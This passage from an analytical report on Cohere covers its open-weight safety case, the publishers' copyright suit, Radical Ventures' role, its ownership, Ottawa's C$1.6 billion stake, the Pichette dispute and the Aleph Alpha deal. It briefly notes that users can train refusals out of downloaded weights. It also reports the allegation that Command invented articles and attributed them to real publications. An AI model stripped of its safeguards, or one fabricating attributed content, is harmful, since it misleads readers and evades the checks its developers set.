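The safety case is weaker. Once someone has downloaded the weights, Cohere cannot withdraw them, and a skilled user can train away many of the model's refusals. Hinton has likened releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop, which is a strong comparison for a model behind the frontier. However, Cohere's own framework rates malware as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, and a stranger who downloads Command A+ has no such supervision. Cohere acknowledges in the framework that the same model would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot.

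Open weights have a safety benefit because outside researchers can test the model without asking permission, which makes up for some of what Cohere leaves out of its own account.

### Outside assessments and the copyright suit

Outsiders have assessed Cohere's documents more than its conduct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the 2022 principles, according to its *What development of LLM best practices means for the enterprise*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes Cohere's framework among twelve published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inclusion shows that Cohere published a policy but does not indicate the policy's quality.

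Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Cohere's Command 34 points out of 100 in October 2023 for openness about matters such as training data and labour, slightly below the average of 37 for ten developers. Cohere has since published its framework and the weights of several models, so the score is a poor guide to its transparency today.

In February 2025 a group of publishers including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Toronto Star* sued Cohere in New York. They accuse it of copying thousands of articles to train its models and of reproducing or closely summarising articles for users. They also allege that Command invented articles and attributed them to real publications, so the suit concerns reliability as well as copyright. Cohere called the suit frivolous.

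In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon rejected Cohere's request to dismiss parts of the case, including the claims about summaries and false attribution. She did not decide whether Cohere had broken the law, or whether training on the articles was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence.

### Did Radical shape any of this?

Radical has published its own framework, Responsible AI for Startups, which investors and founders can use to examine a young company's risks. It came out years after Radical first invested in Cohere, so it played no part in that decision. Jacobs has also spoken in favour of regulating AI.

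Radical had ways to influence Cohere's policy. Jacobs was on the board by about 2023, and an investor that co-leads a round can ask for commitments before it pays. But there is no public evidence that Radical influenced the policy in either way. Cohere thanks the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its safety framework, but does not mention Radical or any other investor. The framework gives the board no role in approving models for release.

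Jacobs and Gomez both favour some regulation and want AI to be widely used in business. They could have reached those views separately, or Gomez could have influenced Jacobs. Board minutes or the terms of Radical's investments might show which happened, but private companies rarely publish either.

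## What the relationship meant for Canada's frontier AI ambitions

People who call Cohere a Canadian AI company may mean that its founders started it in Canada, that its headquarters are there, or that Canadians own it or control it. A company can fit only some of these descriptions, as a start-up would if it kept its head office in Toronto after foreign investors had bought most of its shares.

| Meaning | Does Cohere fit? | Why |
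|---|---|---|
| Founded in Canada | Yes | Gomez, Frosst and Zhang started it in Toronto |
| Headquarters in Canada | Yes | Its head office is in Toronto, and it has promised Ottawa to stay in Canada |
| Owned by Canadians | Partly | Canadian funds hold shares, but so do many foreign investors |
| Controlled by Canadians | Unclear | The founders run it, but the investors' voting rights and vetoes are private |

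Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to a count by the data firm CB Insights cited in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). The Canadian investors include Radical, Inovia, PSP Investments, HOOPP and Bell Ventures, while the foreign ones include Index Ventures, Tiger Global, Nvidia, Salesforce and Schwarz Group. Because Cohere is private, outsiders can't calculate how much each group owns, and the shares held by its founders and employees could determine whether Canadian or foreign shareholders own more of the company.

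A shareholder's control over a company can be out of proportion to their stake. Founders can hold shares with extra votes, and an investor with a few per cent of a company can negotiate a board seat or a veto over its sale.

### From the Vector Institute to the federal treasury

Jacobs was involved in Canadian AI policy before Cohere existed. In 2017, he and Poutanen started Radical and helped found the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre meant to keep AI scientists in Canada. Vector, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton became the three institutes at the centre of Canada's first national AI strategy. Cohere now has research relationships with all three.

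Canadian public investment in Cohere became more direct over time. Two public pension investors put money into Radical's 2019 fund, which may have made the first investment in Cohere. One of them, PSP, bought Cohere shares directly in 2024. That December the federal government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing. HOOPP and the Business Development Bank of Canada bought shares in 2025. The federal government owns the bank, so it had an indirect stake in Cohere a year before it announced a direct one.

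Radical may have helped bring in PSP, which had been its limited partner for five years. There is much less reason to think that Radical brought in the federal government. The best-documented advocate is Patrick Pichette of Inovia. In a November 2025 submission to the government's AI strategy task force, he urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. At about that time, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, was already saying, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion."

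### What Ottawa is buying

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the federal investment at Mila on 29 October 2026. Ottawa will buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares on what Carney called a commercial basis, alongside private investors. If it spends the whole amount and Cohere reaches its target valuation, the federal stake will be:

C$1.6 billion / C$35.7 billion = 4.5%

That is nearly 23% of the money Cohere hopes to raise in the round, but only a small share of the company. Ordinary shares on that scale would not let Ottawa block a sale or choose the chief executive. Any such powers would come from terms the government has not announced. In *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, Scott (2026) reported that venture capitalists were still asking what control the deal gives Ottawa and what milestones Cohere must hit.

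The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement lists the public conditions. Cohere published a separate, longer list a week later.

| | Conditions of the federal investment | Cohere's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | At least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | More than 1,500 roles by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical |
| Computing and research | At least C$1.7 billion for additional computing in Canada by 2030 | More than C$4 billion for research, development and AI infrastructure, 2024 to 2031 |
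| Location | Keep Canadian incorporation and headquarters | – |
| Universities and students | Research partnerships, and openings for students and recent graduates | More than 250 paid student roles by 2029; work with the universities of Toronto and Waterloo |
| Safety | Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | – |

The C$4 billion includes spending since 2024, so not all of it is new. In its plan, Cohere also mentions a C$309 million deal to rent computing from Bell AI Fabric. Bell is therefore a supplier to Cohere as well as an investor and a customer, and some of the money Cohere raises will go back to Bell. The federal condition on computing is stricter because it covers only additional infrastructure, and the amount required is slightly larger than the federal investment.

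C$1.6 billion for 1,000 jobs works out to C$1.6 million a job. That would be far too much to pay as a grant, but Ottawa is getting shares that it could sell later, perhaps at a profit.

Ottawa will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress, so it can presumably hold back money if Cohere falls behind. If the last payment comes before 2030, Ottawa will need another way to enforce the promises that run to that year. The headquarters promise has no published end date, and the announcement doesn't specify a penalty for breaking it. Cohere could also keep its head office in Toronto while putting most of its new research jobs elsewhere, so the conditions on jobs and computing are more useful.

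Scott reported that this is probably Ottawa's largest equity investment in a single private technology company, and three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund. More such deals are likely. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and expects the state to do more to create domestic champions (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*).

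The AI minister, Evan Solomon, defends the stakes as a way to stop promising companies from leaving. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, cites the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent as examples of companies Canada has been losing to foreign buyers or to the United States. Soltys also quotes Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, who objects that Ottawa is becoming owner, funder, customer and regulator of the same companies. These roles can conflict. Fining Cohere lowers the value of the government's own shares, and a department choosing software may feel pressure to pick the company that taxpayers partly own.

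### The dispute over Patrick Pichette

In November, that worry extended to Pichette. Carney had chosen him in September to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is supposed to modernise government services and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. Pichette had been on Cohere's board and worked at Inovia, which invested in Cohere's latest round.

On 19 November Conservative MPs on the House of Commons government operations committee asked whether he could benefit from federal support for Cohere. Dan Mazier, one of them, questioned him about his 2025 submission to the task force. McIntyre reported Pichette's answers:

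- He left Cohere's board when he took the government job and has not been in contact with the company since.
- He knew in the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment.
- He had no part in Inovia's latest investment, and had no idea whether Inovia still held Cohere shares.
- His Inovia investments would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks".
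- The agency's chief operating officer will handle any decision involving Cohere.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what happens to them. It works best once the trustee has replaced the original holdings, because until then the owner still knows roughly what the trust contains. Stakes in venture funds are hard to sell quickly, so Pichette could know for years that he probably has a financial interest in Cohere. His uncertainty about Inovia's shares is also a little surprising, because Cohere had named Inovia as an investor three weeks before the hearing.

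If the chief operating officer makes the decisions, Pichette takes no part in them, but that officer presumably reports to him. An official outside the agency would be more independent. Still, McIntyre's account contains no evidence that Pichette influenced the federal investment after he joined the government, or that he has steered any contract to Cohere.

The dispute concerns Inovia, not Radical. The two firms co-led Cohere's 2025 round, but they are separate businesses with separate funds, and Pichette worked at Inovia.

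### Aleph Alpha and the German stake

Cohere was becoming partly German as Ottawa prepared to make it a national champion. In April 2026 it announced a deal with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, two months after Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, describes the deal as an acquisition. The combined company will keep Cohere's name, and Gomez will run it. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that on 29 October Cohere was "in the final steps" of the purchase.

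Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, could get Cohere shares in two ways. It committed US$600 million in financing when the companies announced the deal (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). If it spends all of that on Series E shares at the target valuation, those shares will amount to 2.4% of Cohere. It should also receive Cohere shares in exchange for its stake in Aleph Alpha.

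The size of that second holding is uncertain. If Aleph Alpha's owners get 10% of the combined company, according to the unconfirmed report, and a full Series E dilutes this to 8%, Schwarz would need only a little over a quarter of Aleph Alpha to match Ottawa's 4.5%. The German retailer could well own more of the combined company than the Canadian government does.

That wouldn't give Schwarz control of Cohere, and it might help the company. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, points out that Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition nobody has yet tested. A German shareholder may help Cohere win European customers who would otherwise regard it as foreign. But if Cohere has to seem European to the German government while remaining Canadian enough for Ottawa, the two governments may eventually disagree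 about what it should do, such as where to put a data centre.

### What sovereign AI requires

Sovereign AI broadly means AI that a country or institution can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Nolan describes several versions. Some people ask only that sensitive data never leave the country. Others want control of the data that a system learns from or processes, and the most demanding want the ability to train frontier models from scratch. A government can therefore announce progress on sovereignty without saying which version it means.

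Gomez wants sovereign control of the whole AI chain, including data centres, chips and models. In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's model Mythos, and he treated this as proof of his case. "You can absolutely just have access revoked", he told Nolan. Days earlier, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, had called the alternative to sovereign AI "digital serfdom". He accepts that most countries cannot own every part. He wants democracies to share capacity and back a few champions, and Cohere would be an obvious candidate.

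Private deployment already gives a Canadian bank or ministry much of this. Gomez says that Cohere cannot cut off the service. But that protection comes from the way Cohere delivers the software. Mistral, the French AI company, also sells models that customers can run on their own computers, sometimes offline, and a Canadian hospital running one that way would be just as safe from a sudden shutdown.

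A Canadian developer is most useful to customers who will need newer models, because it can keep training them under Canadian law and Ottawa has more influence over it than over a company in Paris. But Cohere still depends on imported chips. Nolan cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. If a foreign government stopped exports, a data centre in Canada could keep running its existing chips but could not replace them.

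### Did Radical's backing matter?

The case that Radical mattered to Canada depends on three claims: early Canadian capital was scarce, Radical's money helped Cohere start and stay in Toronto, and Cohere gives Canada an ability it would otherwise lack.

The later rounds offer some support for the claim that Canadian investors were scarce. Foreign firms led Cohere's Series A and B, and no Canadian firm led a round until Inovia did in 2023. But these rounds also show that Cohere could attract foreign money easily enough once it had something to sell. An American seed investor might well have taken the risk in 2019, since Gomez had co-written the transformer paper, Frosst had worked with Hinton, and several famous researchers soon put in their own money. Radical was one of the few early Canadian investors, but not necessarily the only investor available to Cohere.

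It is harder to judge whether Radical's investment kept Cohere in Toronto. All three founders had studied there and two had worked there for Google, so they had good reasons to stay whoever invested. Gomez said in the federal announcement that they founded Cohere in Canada because they believed the country could build AI companies that compete globally. But the government was committing C$1.6 billion at the time, so he was unlikely to mention it if they had nearly moved to California. Cohere also stayed in Toronto after foreign investors led two rounds in a row.

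American investors often prefer a start-up to incorporate in Delaware, and a company with an American board has more reasons to hire in San Francisco, but Jacobs wanted a Canadian company from the start. The departures that worry Solomon show that the pull of the United States is real. Radical probably made it easier for the founders to stay in Canada, where they already wanted to be. Evidence of a 2019 offer that required them to move would make the case for Radical's influence much stronger, but neither Jacobs nor the founders have described one.

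Whether Canada would lose something without Cohere depends on what "frontier" means. BetaKit's *Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) reports that Frosst counts only four countries at the frontier: the United States, China, France and Canada. He meant the engineering needed to build large language models from scratch. Very few companies outside the United States and China can build them that way, and if Cohere closed, Canada would lose much of its experience in doing so.

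If "frontier" is used in its stricter sense, to mean the most capable models at a given time, Cohere appears to be behind. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Gomez has said the company isn't competing at "the very frontier". The views of a reporter and a chief executive are weaker evidence than independent tests that give every company's models the same tasks, but Gomez's statement is more credible because he had a strong commercial reason to say the opposite.

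Being behind matters more for some uses than others. A model from last year can summarise case files well, but it would be a poor substitute for Mythos if Canada lost access to the best tools for finding flaws in its computer systems. Gomez warns about this kind of dependence.

### From "ROI, not AGI" to building the frontier

Cohere used to promote the fact that it was staying out of the race to AGI. Its slogan was "ROI, not AGI", and Maclean's quotes Frosst as having no wish to build "a god inside a computer". But when Cohere announced its Series E, the three founders also published a post about who gets to build frontier AI. The headline of Dina's report on the round quotes the phrase "frontier fatalism", presumably the belief that only a few giant companies can build the best models. Telecompaper reported that the money would support Cohere's ambition to build frontier models as an alternative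 to American and Chinese ones.

The founders haven't necessarily contradicted themselves, because a company can try to build the best model for banks and governments without believing that it will lead to AGI, or wanting it to. The new ambition is harder to reconcile with Gomez's other argument, that the frontier was a contest over who could spend the most. A round of up to US$5 billion improves Cohere's position, though perhaps not by enough. The federal condition requires Cohere to spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing by 2030, or about C$425 million a year if spread over four years. Cohere can buy more computing abroad, but its largest rivals spend billions.
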